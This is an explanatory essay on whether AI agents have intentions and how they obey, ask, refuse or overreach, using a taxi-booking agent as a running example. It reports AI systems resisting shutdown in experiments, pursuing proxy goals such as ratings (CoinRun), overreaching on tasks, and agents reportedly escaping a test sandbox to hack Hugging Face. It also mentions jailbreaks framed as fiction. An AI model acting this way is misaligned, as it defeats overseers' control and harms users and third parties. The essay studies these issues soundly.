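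The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque put this into logic in "Intention is choice with commitment" (1990). They built intention out of what they called a persistent goal. In simplified form, an agent has a persistent goal p if:

- it has the goal that p will be true later,
- it believes that p isn't true now, and
- it won't drop the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be.

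Intending to do something then means having a persistent goal of doing it knowingly. An agent committed in this way would still send the taxi if the airline cancelled the flight, because getting her to the airport would be possible and not yet done. Cohen and Levesque therefore also defined a version in which the agent may drop the goal once its reason for the goal is gone.

Whether the taxi agent has such commitments depends on how its developers built it. The agent doesn't run between Monday's conversation and Wednesday's, so its intention, if it has one, is a note in a file and a program that will act on it. If the system deletes the note to save space, the goal disappears without the agent having concluded anything. By Cohen and Levesque's definition, the agent then never had a persistent goal, though the same would be true of a person who forgot.

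Daniel Dennett's test is the easiest for a machine to pass. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he argues that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly on them. If we assume that the agent wants the woman to catch her flight, we can predict, without knowing how it works inside, that it will book an earlier taxi when the motorway closes and try another firm when the first has no cars. Assuming that it wants more traffic doesn't help us predict anything it does, since it never picks a road because it is the busiest.

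An agent with no memory between conversations might meet Dennett's standard for having intentions while it is making a booking, but still lack the commitments that interest Bratman. This matters if its user gives it an order on Monday to carry out on Thursday.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Cohen and Levesque's logic includes no method for finding out what a trained system intends. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues say in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) that such logics don't easily accommodate statistical learning, and propose a definition of intention that researchers can test.

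On one account, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would serve the agent just as well once that outcome was guaranteed. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, he would still light it. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

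The central condition of the formal definition is:

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed in W]

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for what to do in each situation, and π̂ is another policy it could have followed. U measures how good the result is by the agent's own standards. Y is a set of outcomes. The right-hand side holds them at the values they would have had under π, but only in the circumstances W. The definition also requires that Y and W contain nothing unnecessary.

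Suppose catching the flight is worth 100, the taxi costs 30, and the woman will miss her flight without it.

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Book the taxi | 70 |
| Don't book | 0 |
| Don't book, but she arrives on time anyway | 100 |
| Don't book, but the extra traffic appears anyway | 0 |

Arriving on time passes the test because, if it were guaranteed, not booking would be worth 100, which is above the required 70. The extra traffic fails because, if only the traffic were guaranteed, not booking would still be worth 0. Guaranteeing both would also make not booking worth 100, but the traffic adds nothing to that value, so the rule against unnecessary outcomes excludes it.

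The circumstances matter when she might have arrived without the agent's help. If a night bus would get her there on time on 60% of mornings, not booking is worth 60 and the agent still books. Guaranteeing her arrival on the mornings when the bus fails raises the value of not booking to 100, while guaranteeing it on the other mornings changes nothing. So by this definition, the agent didn't intentionally cause her arrival on a morning when the bus would have been on time. She might object that it meant to get her there on either kind of morning, but the definition is stricter than ordinary speech here because it covers only outcomes that the agent's choice affects.

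An agent also intends the steps it takes towards its goal. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and intends to get the beans, work the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If the taxi agent stopped the woman from shutting it down so that it could finish the booking, it would have intended to stop her, even if its final aim was harmless.

What an agent intends depends on what it believes. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Louis sets off to kill his uncle, loses control of his car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. He didn't intend to kill his uncle that way. Since nobody can read a machine's beliefs directly, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test, in which the experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that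 the two versions agree if the system always does what is best by its own standards, however its circumstances change, and departs from its alternative policy only when it strictly gains.

We could test the taxi agent by telling it that the woman's brother is waiting outside to drive her. If it stops booking, that is evidence that it was booking to get her there. Unlike the earlier test for whether a machine is following its user, which changed what she wanted, this one keeps her wishes the same and tells the machine that she can get there without its help.

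### What the test found in GPT-4

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. In one case, a user thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin unless the user was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first reply to get the user to seek help.

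In another case, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting if the user had suggested an apple. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then moved on to "banana".

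The most awkward result came from a request to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, like Louis with the pedestrian, in which case they think the teaching was unintentional. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the word "C-4" shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case they think the teaching might have been intentional.

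These are individual conversations, and Ward and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 behaved in each way. The C-4 case also shows a general problem with testing a language model by adding a sentence, because the sentence can change more than the outcome it is supposed to guarantee. Telling the taxi agent about the brother might make it stop because she will now arrive on time, or because people who mention a lift usually don't want a taxi.

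The behavioural test is also very easy to pass. A thermostat switches off the heating if something else keeps the room warm, so by this test it seems to intend a warm room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their test could attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems, and reply that the test becomes more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. A system that finds new routes to the same result in many unfamiliar situations fits that model much better than a thermostat.

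### Why the training objective isn't the motive

Knowing what developers trained a system to do isn't enough to tell us what it intends, as the video game CoinRun shows. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept running to the end, even if the coin was directly in front of it. By Ward and colleagues' test, getting the coin wasn't enough to explain what the agent did. An agent trained on levels with coins in many different places went for the coin wherever it was, and did not run to the end when a coin was in front of it.

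The reward was for the same thing in both cases. Training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward, but it doesn't directly set what was rewarded as the agent's goal. If running to the end and getting the coin always go together, an agent pursuing either aim gets the same reward. The same explanation applies to Christiano's comparison with evolution, which selected people for reproductive fitness without making it their aim.

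Suppose the taxi agent's developers reward it whenever users rate a trip highly. It might learn to aim for getting people to their flights, getting high ratings, or sending a reassuring confirmation message. These aims would produce much the same behavior as long as good trips, high ratings and reassuring messages went together. Ward and colleagues' test could help tell them apart. If the agent stops trying to get the woman a taxi once it learns that she will give it a high rating whatever happens, it was probably aiming for the rating.

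This also counts against Samuel's claim that all of a machine's apparent intentions come from its programmer. Nobody who built the first CoinRun agent meant it to run past the coin, so if it had an aim, the aim wasn't theirs.

### The case against machine intentions

So far the evidence concerns what we might call functional intention, which is a matter of how a system behaves and what its behaviour responds to. Some philosophers and scientists think this leaves out what makes human intentions real. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible for anything. His conclusion is about responsibility, but the argument would also rule out intention in any sense that involves taking something on as one's own. It goes as follows:

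1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. An agent with these has the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither, and so lack that kind of free will.
5. So they aren't morally responsible.

"Intentionality" here is a technical term for being about something, and beliefs and perceptions have it as well as intentions. A state's intentionality is intrinsic if the state means something to the system that has it, as your thought that there is a dog in the yard means something to you. It is derived if the meaning comes from how others interpret the state. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because we use it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made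 a mistake. Keshet thinks a language model's words are like the thermometer's reading.

Keshet supports this with an argument from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a room, answering messages in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough for understanding. Keshet adds Stevan Harnad's problem of how symbols get their meaning if a system can define them only by other symbols. The taxi agent has learned how the word "flight" relates to other words, but has no experience of aeroplanes. Models that also process images and sound have more contact with the world, but Keshet cites studies in which their output still depended mainly on text.

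The title of his paper refers to how language models write. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a program usually draws one at random. Given the same request, the model might therefore book a taxi for 4.30 on one run and 4.45 on another. Keshet argues that the model hasn't chosen between the two times, because randomness makes an action unpredictable without making it anyone's. He doesn't think "reasoning" models choose either, though they may write out several solutions and keep the most frequent or highest-scoring one. On his view, they haven't recognised any of the solutions as giving them a reason.

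He also argues that a model doesn't stand by what it writes. It may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, with no way of reconciling the two. He replies to Dennett's followers that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it, but doesn't make the beliefs meaningful to the system.

Keshet is right that drawing a number at random isn't choosing, but we would expect to find the agent's reasons in the calculation before the draw. If the model gives a 99% probability to an early taxi when the motorway is closed and to a later one when it is open, that calculation produces the difference. Keshet calls the calculation statistical, and infers that the model has no grasp of meaning because its training objective doesn't include meaning or truth. That is no safer than inferring a motive from the objective, since evolution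 produced creatures that understand things without selecting for understanding as such.

He allows that intrinsic intentionality may be a physical process, so he needs a reason to think that this process lacks it. A description of a brain as cells passing signals would leave out meaning too. His argument is strongest where he asks for positive evidence that anything matters to the model or that it regards its actions as its own. Neither a successful prediction nor Ward and colleagues' test provides such evidence.

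Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, have the more practical worry that researchers have been too quick to find intentions in machines, though they don't deny that machines could have them. They compare studies of AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals people don't want it to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe delighted her trainers by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" used sixteen signs to beg for an orange.

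Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the AI studies they review, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and stories that lead the model towards bad behaviour. In some experiments, researchers told a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, then reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. A control experiment could tell the model to recommend one dessert, add that another was better, and check whether it wavered as often. If it did, contradictory instructions might explain both results.

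They also object to particular words. A model that can tell test transcripts from ordinary conversations may not know that it is being tested itself. Before saying that a model is deceiving someone, researchers should show that it represents the truth while saying something else. If the taxi agent tells the woman that her car is on its way when it isn't, it may have lied, or it may have misread the firm's message.

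Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor. Playing a gangster convincingly doesn't show that an actor wants to break people's legs, and a model can play many parts. This is a good reason not to infer that GPT-4 has a lasting character from one case in which it steered a user towards saying "banana". But if an actor playing a travel agent books a real taxi with a customer's money, the taxi will still come. The functional intention belongs to the model in a particular role with particular instructions and tools, and it may disappear when those change.

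### Scoring functional intention

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want to measure this kind of intention so that developers can decide how much of it to build in. They would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities:

- purpose, or keeping to a stable objective;
- foresight, or anticipating the consequences;
- volition, or starting things without a prompt;
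- temporal commitment, or persisting over time and through interruptions;
- coherence, or choosing means that fit its ends.

The average gives one of five levels, with cut-offs at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Evaluators would test the system with planning problems and tasks that require several tools, and interrupt it to see whether it returns to its plan.

We might give the taxi agent 4 for purpose, 3 for foresight, 1 for volition, 2 for temporal commitment and 3 for coherence. Its average of 2.6 puts it at level 2. If its developers gave it a reliable memory between conversations and its temporal commitment rose to 4, its average would be 3.0 and it would reach level 3. This illustrates Chiappetta and Mahari's main claim, that functional intention depends on design choices such as memory, planning and access to tools. They recommend supervising agents more closely at higher levels.

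They haven't yet tested the method on real systems. Their only worked example is an imaginary contract-drafting program, which they place at about 3.0. They say that the cut-offs are provisional and that nobody has checked whether different evaluators would agree.

Not all five qualities bear on intention, either. An agent that did only what the woman ordered would score low on volition, but a nurse who gives a drug only because the doctor ordered it still intends to give it. With the five qualities weighted equally, a system that never started anything by itself could still average 3.2 and reach level 3. The score is more useful for judging how much supervision a system needs, which is how Chiappetta and Mahari mean people to use it.

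*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes measures called "agency" and the "intention quotient" for systems that make decisions under uncertainty. After an accident, investigators would use these measures, together with scenarios that differ from what happened, to help determine responsibility for the harm.

### Law without machine intentions

Many laws depend on what someone intended, and courts have to apply them before philosophers agree on whether a machine can intend anything. If a machine has no intentions, people might escape liability by getting it to act for them. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes that the law treat AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks, and hold the people who build and use them responsible.

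The law already has two ways to judge conduct without finding an actual intention. It sometimes attributes one. For example, American tort law treats people who know that a result is substantially certain as if they had wanted it. It can also compare conduct with an external standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin would use both for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would ask whether the people behind it took reasonable care.

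On this presumption, the taxi agent intends to add to the traffic, although it doesn't by Ward and colleagues' definition. Ordinary speech is also divided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man whose job is to pump water into a house and who keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. We would say that he poisons the people inside intentionally, although he only wants his pay and doesn't intend to harm them. The law has good reason to treat him as if he meant to harm them, because they die whether or not he intended it.

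If the agent agrees to an expensive fare that the woman can't cancel, she can't get out of the contract by saying she didn't know what the agent was doing. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can make a contract even if no person knew about it. They also think that using a machine in place of a human shouldn't lower the standard of care people owe. A company that gives financial advice through an AI would owe its clients the same high standard as a human adviser.

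In some areas, the standard would be stricter for machines than for people. In the United States, someone who makes a false accusation against a public figure is liable only if they knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was true. This protects people from being frightened out of speaking, but Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI programs have no liberty to protect and can't be frightened. If a language model invents a list of crimes for a real person, a court should ask whether its designers were careless in training, testing and filtering it, much as it would with a defective product.

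In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose letting the law treat some AI conduct as intentional. They suggest factors for deciding when to do this for a particular legal purpose, and cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed their own strategies. Like Ayres and Balkin, they don't want to make AI systems legal persons.

Ayres and Balkin's approach also works for a machine that has no peers to set the standard for its best efforts, because a court can compare its developers' testing with other developers'. The approach helps the woman less before anything has gone wrong. If the agent is aiming at good ratings, she would like to know that before she relies on it for a flight, and she can't learn it from having a right to compensation.

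### What obeying and trying require

Conforming to an order or a wish requires no intention at all, since even Yudkowsky's mindless Outcome Pump could do it.

Functional intention seems to be enough for trying. If the taxi agent rings another firm when the first has no cars, and stops when the brother turns up, it has an aim that guides what it does, which should satisfy both Ludwig and Yaffe. It also meets Christiano's condition if it would have switched to the train had the woman wanted that. Trying would require more only if, as some philosophers think, it is an act of will that people are aware of from the inside.

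To obey, a machine must act because of the order itself, and we can test for this too. Suppose the woman orders the agent to book her a train, although it knows that a taxi would suit her better by her own standards. If it books the train, and would also follow orders that have nothing in common except that she gave them, then her order works as what Hart calls a content-independent reason. If it doesn't reconsider the taxi after she gives the order, the order is also peremptory. A machine could do all this whether or not anything mattered to it.

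But obeying can also mean accepting that someone has the right to give you orders. A soldier who swears an oath regards himself as bound by it, and if he breaks it, he may feel ashamed and has to answer for it. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action distinguishes goal-directed activity, such as a spider's, from intentional action, and both from the autonomous acts of self-conscious people. Accepting an authority seems to belong with the autonomous acts. Functional tests can show that the taxi agent behaves as if bound by the woman's orders, but not that it regards itself as bound.

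If an agent promises to do its best to find a user a taxi, she can rely on the promise as a prediction, provided such agents usually do keep looking. If it doesn't find one and she misses her flight, she may have a claim against the company that built it. She would have grounds to blame the agent itself only if it could make a commitment in Keshet's sense, and nobody has yet shown that it can.

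## Carrying out an order when the wish is uncertain

A machine that aims to do what its user wants still has to act when it isn't sure what that is. Suppose Christiano's shopper thinks there is a 70% chance that H wants apples and a 30% chance that H wants oranges. The right fruit is worth 10 to H and the wrong fruit is worth nothing, so buying apples is worth 7 on average. If the shopper calls H first, H is sure to get the right fruit, which is worth 10 minus the time and annoyance of the call. Calling is therefore better than guessing if the time and annoyance amount to less than 3.

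The shopper could also buy both fruits, which is worth 10 minus the extra price. That is better than ringing if the extra fruit costs less than the call. But a machine can't always satisfy both possible wishes. For example, the woman can't sell her father's house to both a family and a charity.

### When a wrong guess is expensive

Now suppose H wants the fruit for a guest who is dangerously allergic to the other kind, so a wrong choice is worth −100. Guessing is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23. Going home with nothing is better, at 0, and a call is better still if making it subtracts less than 10. Buying both is no longer safe, because it puts the dangerous fruit in H's kitchen.

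The table shows what each choice is worth if a call costs 1.

| Chance that H wants apples | Guess, if a mistake costs nothing | Guess, if a mistake costs 100 | Ring first | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | −23 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 9.99 | 9.89 | 9 | 0 |

If a mistake is harmless, the shopper should stop ringing H once it is more than 90% sure what H wants. If a mistake costs 100, the shopper should keep ringing until it is about 99.1% sure. Buying nothing is best only if the shopper can't reach H and is less than about 91% sure.

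The shopper also has to know that the stakes are high. Suppose it is 95% sure about the apples and assigns probability q to a guest being allergic. Guessing is then worth 9.5 − 5q, so the shopper should ring if q is more than 0.1. A shopper that has never heard of food allergies would set q at zero and buy the apples without ringing.

If the shopper can undo a mistake, it can act first and tell H what it assumed. Suppose it buys apples, messages H to say so, and exchanges them for oranges if H objects. If an exchange reduces the value of the errand by 4, the expected value is 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 8.8. This is better than calling H first if a call would reduce the value by more than 1.2. The plan only works if H reads the message in time.

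Large tasks contain many small choices, and a machine that considers them one at a time can ask too few questions. For example, a machine planning a party might have twenty details to settle, each worth 1 point to the user if the machine gets it right. If it is 90% sure about each, asking about one gains only 0.1 points on average. If each interruption takes away 0.2 points, the machine will never ask, and it will get two details wrong on average. A single message that lists all twenty gains 2 points on average, so it is worth sending if reading and answering it takes away less than that.

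Mirsky (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that a robot's questions can improve a team's work, but that people may find them intrusive if they come often or at bad moments. She mentions Clippy, the Microsoft Office assistant that offered unrequested help. Clippy came out of a research project that used probabilities to estimate what users needed.

### Asking when the answer is certain

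If the shopper is certain that H wants apples, it has nothing to learn by calling H. As in the Off-Switch Game, even a call that takes very little effort then isn't worth making unless H enjoys being asked.

Another reason to ask is to get permission. Even if you are certain that your neighbour would lend you her car, you take it without permission if you don't ask her. Similarly, the machine selling the house might be certain that the woman would agree to spend £5,000 of her savings on the damp. It would learn nothing new from her agreement, but it would then be authorised to spend the money. Her bank could also check that she had agreed, but not that the machine was right about what she would have said.

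This reason applies only to actions the machine doesn't yet have authority to take. H has already left the choice of fruit to the shopper, so a shopper that knows H wants apples needn't ring for permission to buy them. But if the shop is closed, knowing that H wants apples doesn't authorise it to break in. An all-knowing machine would have no reason to ask what its orders meant, but it could still have to ask before going beyond them.

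### How wrong a machine can be and still be trying

Christiano's shopper counts as aligned when it buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, because it is trying to do what that person wants. Wei Dai replied with the example of an AI that has a hand-coded method for working out what its user wants. The method generally works well but misses the user's objection to "mindcrimes", such as running simulated minds that suffer. Dai thought that some errors about a user's wishes must be so bad that the AI no longer counts as trying to do what the user wants, but he didn't know which errors Christiano would consider that bad.

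Christiano answered that an AI that fails to notice the problem with mindcrime is trying to do what its user wants but making a moral error. He contrasted it with an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone. That AI keeps its plan secret because it knows its user doesn't want this, so it isn't trying to do what the user wants. He accepted that an AI could in theory kill everyone, even secretly, by mistake while trying to help, and he thought any sensible definition would have to allow for this.

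Dai suggested measuring alignment by degree. An AI would be X% aligned if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano objected that this wouldn't measure how the AI behaves with the computing power it really has. It could have a dangerously poor model of people even if it would never misunderstand anyone with unlimited computing power. He had no formal definition of his own, and said there might be no sharp line between success and failure.

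Another participant wanted a stricter condition, under which a developer's moral error shouldn't automatically lead to a catastrophe. Christiano preferred to keep such problems separate from alignment. Suppose someone credibly threatens to blow up the world, and an AI gives in when its user would, on reflection, have wanted it to refuse. He wouldn't call this a failure of alignment, since people would face the same problem without an AI.

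Dai's hardest case combines two systems. One imitates a well-meaning person and puts questions to the other, which is much more powerful. The imitation carelessly asks a question that leads the powerful system to pursue something harmful. It is hard to say whether this is a failure of motive or of competence. Christiano said the combination isn't aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such a question. If he is right, a system can be trying to do what its user wants in one situation and not in another, even if nobody has changed it.

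The size of a machine's error is a poor guide to whether it is trying to do what its user wants. A shopper who misreads a label and brings home something poisonous has made a terrible mistake, but he may have been doing his best for H. Another shopper buys oranges when H slightly prefers tangerines, and keeps buying them after H complains, even though he understands the complaint. His error is tiny, but he isn't trying to get what H wants.

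A better test is how the machine responds to correction. Suppose the user in Dai's example tells the AI that she objects to the simulated minds. If it stops, it was using its method only as a best guess at her wishes. If it carries on because its method gives no weight to her objection, it is aiming at whatever the method produces, like the machine in the dispute with Loosemore that kept maximising B001 after its programmers protested. Dai's description fits both kinds of AI, which may be why the example is hard to judge.

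This test requires the machine to understand enough to tell H from other people, recognise a complaint, and connect the complaint with something it did. Christiano similarly makes an exception for systems that can't recognise or communicate with H. A machine could meet this minimum of understanding on some subjects and not on others. If it understood complaints about late deliveries but didn't understand grief, it could try to deliver the woman's post when she wanted it. It would be much less clear what it was trying to do if she asked it to clear her father's bedroom.

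A machine that responds to correction can still do irreparable harm before anyone corrects it. Rohin Shah thought a well-motivated AI would probably realise that it should avoid drastic, irreversible actions until it understood its user's values better. Dai asked how it could identify such actions before it understood those values. For instance, a machine that cares only about floor space would consider demolishing a house reversible, because someone can build another the same size, but the woman would not.

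One commenter replied to Dai that a machine might recognise drastic actions without knowing what anyone wants. It could measure how much an action would change its ability to pursue a range of other goals, even randomly chosen ones. Buying apples would hardly affect most goals, while spending all of H's savings would affect many. He reported promising experiments that he had not yet published. But the measure could easily miss a harm that matters to only one person, such as the loss of the last letter her father wrote to her.

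### What OpenAI tells its models to do

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions "as appropriate". It also tells them to take extra care with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

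Much as in the fruit example, but without the numbers, a model has to judge for itself how sure it is, how bad a mistake would be and how much the user would mind a question. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI made the instruction to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions a guideline, its weakest kind of rule. A user can override a guideline without saying so. In OpenAI's example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

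Apart from the guidelines, OpenAI ranks instructions mainly by who gives them. A user's instructions override the guidelines, those of the developer who built the application override the user's, and OpenAI's own override the developer's. Root rules rank highest. Nobody can override them, and they mostly forbid things, such as helping to cause a catastrophe. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. Instructions that the model finds in a web page or a quoted document have no authority unless someone with authority delegates it to them.

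This gives models something like Hart's content-independent reasons. Within the limits set by those above the user, a user's order counts because the user gave it. If a user writes "use British spelling", the model should do so, but it should ignore the same words in a web page it is reading.

However, the user is only one of several parties whose orders count. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not be able to see the developer's instructions and may not share the developer's goals. Suppose the woman sells her house through an estate agency's app, and the agency has told the model to discuss only the agency's services. If she asks the model to compare other agencies, it should normally follow the agency's instruction, so we could call it obedient even though it isn't simply obeying her.

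OpenAI also tells models to set aside instructions they suspect are mistaken. A model that does this could take a deliberate order for a mistake, as Milli and colleagues' robots could. Asking the user would prevent this, as long as the model is unsure enough to ask.

OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 18 August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Both changes are relevant when a user gives an order to a better-informed machine, which may know that thicker icing won't stay on a warm cupcake or that a house won't sell by spring.

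OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, its written rules for how they should behave, and outsiders can't easily tell how far they fall short. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* looks at what OpenAI published about the safety of its coding model GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI discussed restricting the model to a closed environment and avoiding actions that destroy data, but it did not clearly test whether the model stays within an agreed scope more generally, for example by pausing for clarification when it should.

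A good test of whether models ask when they should would include clear requests as well as ambiguous ones, because a model could otherwise do well by asking about everything. Suppose half of a hundred requests are ambiguous, and a model loses 1 point for every question it asks but gains 3 if the request was ambiguous. A model that asks about 90% of the ambiguous requests and 85% of the clear ones scores 47.5. One that asks about just as many ambiguous requests but only 5% of the clear ones scores 87.5. Both would get the same score on a test that contained only ambiguous requests.

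### When a machine should refuse an order

Sometimes a machine understands an order and still has reason not to carry it out. Mirsky's main example is a guide dog. Its handler tells it to go forward, and it refuses because a car is coming. She argues that machines that work with people should be able to do the same, and calls this intelligent disobedience.

In the model she developed with Peter Stone, a machine has a standing goal, such as keeping its handler safe. It also works out what the handler currently wants and how the handler plans to get it. Then it checks whether the plan fits both goals, and if it doesn't, the machine can suggest another plan, ask a question or override the order. A robot guide might notice that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing its handler can't manage. It could immediately suggest a different route to the same destination.

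When a guide dog refuses to walk into traffic, it disobeys its handler's order but follows her wish, since she doesn't want to be run over. She knows less than the dog about the traffic and can't check whether it was right to stop, so she relies on its training and record, much as a user would have to do with a more knowledgeable machine. But the dog knows more than she does only about the traffic, and it has no opinion about whether she should make the trip.

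Mirsky recommends starting with cases where the machine and the people it works with fully share goals, and where designers have set clear limits on when it may act alone. She also wants human designers to keep ultimate control. These limits protect users less than they might seem to, because designers and users are different people. In one of her examples, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. If the user had a legal reason for the odd wording, the checker would have changed the meaning of a document the user may have to sign.

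People can also exploit a machine's ability to refuse orders. Mirsky points out that users already get language models to ignore their safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction. Someone might similarly persuade a machine that it ought to disobey in a particular case, and so get it to override its own safeguards. She suggests a second layer of protection around the ability to disobey.

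Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, concentrate on what should happen after a refusal. They begin with a story by Cohen and Levesque about a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, and twenty minutes later it explains that it had intended to fetch one but decided to do something else. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine that refuses must give reasons, and that its user should sometimes be able to overrule it. They propose that the machine check whether an order is possible, safe, acceptable by legal and moral norms, and efficient. Whether the user can overrule it depends on which check the order fails:

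| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It endangers the user | Yes |
| It endangers the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The machine has something more important to do, or it is another machine's job | In an emergency |

Slavkovik and colleagues let a user overrule a refusal that protects only her, because she can accept a risk to herself but not on behalf of the workers standing next to her. They also say that a handler shouldn't be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car, although according to their table she could. Perhaps the difference is that a surgeon who insists on a risky operation understands the risk, while the handler doesn't know about the car. If so, the machine should tell her about the car and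 ask whether she still wants to go.

The row on norms is harder to defend. One of their examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails. They regard machines as tools that extend a person's will, so they think a user may require one to break a norm if she understands what she is doing and accepts liability. But the recipients, like the workers, haven't agreed to anything, so the reason for not letting her endanger bystanders applies equally to defrauding them. By contrast, a user can't lift OpenAI's root rules by offering to take the blame.

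Examining every order in full would be slow. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest giving the machine a fixed list of orders to refuse, or having it start the checks when something crosses a threshold, such as a low battery or a sign of a moral problem. It could also learn which orders need checking by examining a random sample at first. That would be risky outside a laboratory, because a machine that examined one order in ten would carry out nine in ten dangerous orders while learning.

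All of these proposals assume that the user can make some use of the machine's reasons. The handler can understand "a car is coming" even though she can't see it. But some reasons may be as far beyond a user as infection was beyond Conitzer's ants. Such a user would still have the right to overrule the machine, but she would have no way to judge when to use it.

### Doing more than the user wanted

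A machine can also go wrong by doing too much to carry out an order. Schneier and Raghavan, in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, describe what happened when the AI researcher Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. When he came back, it had found the fault, but along the way it had opened browsers, written its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the fault and started a local web server to collect measurements. Willison called it "relentlessly proactive".

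This story shows that an agent can use many methods its user never thought of, but it doesn't show that the agent went against Willison's wishes. He wanted to know what caused the scroll bar, and the agent found out. A reader of the essay complained that the agent had spent $12 on a problem web developers already knew how to solve. If Willison would rather have kept the $12, the agent overreached by spending it, even though each step was harmless.

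A far more serious case came to light in July 2026. According to an article in *The Register*, which another reader quoted under Schneier and Raghavan's essay, OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The systems involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had left their usual safeguards off to test how well they could find and exploit security flaws. Renato Marinho, a security researcher quoted in the article, warned against alarmism and stressed that the safeguards were missing by design.

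The missing safeguards help explain why the agents were willing to hack, but not why they attacked a company outside the test. OpenAI wanted to know what the agents could break into, and had put them in a closed environment so that they would do it there. It is as if the woman had told her machine to try to break into her own bank account, and it had also broken into her neighbour's.

Schneier and Raghavan propose measuring this kind of behaviour with a "Genie coefficient", named after the Gini coefficient that economists use to measure inequality. It would measure the gap between what an AI did and what a reasonable person would have taken the user's request to mean. They quote an old example from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, because there is water in the cells of the eggplant.

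Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first, which they name after Dionysus, the god who granted Midas his wish, the machine produces something that fits the words of the request but isn't what the user wanted. For example, it changes the user's phone number when asked to deal with spam calls. In the second, which they name after the golem of Jewish legend, the machine produces what the user wanted but harms other things in the process. For example, it breaks into an airline's database and forces a reservation when asked to book a seat on a full flight. A machine can fail in both ways at once. Schneier and Raghavan don't count ordinary mistakes, such as fetching the wrong quarter's sales figures, or cases where an outsider has tricked the machine.

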